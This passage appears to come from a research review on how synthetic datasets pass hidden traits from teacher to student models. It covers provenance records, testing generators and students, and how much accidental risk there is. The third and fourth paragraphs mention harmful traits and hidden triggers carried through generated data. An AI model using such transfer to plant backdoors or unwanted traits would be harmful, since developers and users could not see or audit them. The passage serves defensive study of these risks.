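If a dataset can teach a model something that a reader can't find in it, developers also need to know how the dataset was made. A useful record would list the exact model that wrote each part, its instructions, the source documents, and any model that filtered or ranked the results. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking this provenance and testing the generator itself for unwanted traits. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records with audits of the finished model.

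Such records are hard to complete when several organizations have handled the data. For example, Motif 3's developers relied heavily on NVIDIA's collections, which include text that Alibaba's models rewrote. A web crawl may also contain unlabeled pages written by models.

Testing the generator is not enough either. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how they had learned them. The student's training also matters, because a dataset that looks harmless in a trial where all parameters are trained could have a strong effect when only a small adapter is trained. A developer therefore needs to test the student under the settings it will use.

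The accidental risk is probably limited. Most experiments involve simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, and use data that comes entirely from a teacher with a strong version of the trait. Even then, some traits don't transfer, and those that do may appear only with certain prompts. There is less evidence that more serious traits transfer, but it includes Cloud's experiments with harmful teachers. Feng and colleagues also cite an October 2026 paper that reports the transfer of learned abilities and hidden triggers.

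The effect is also strongest when teacher and student start from the same model, as in self-training. In that case, the developer usually controls the generator and can test it before using its output. Developers know less about the generator behind a downloaded dataset, but it is less likely to have started from the same model as the student.
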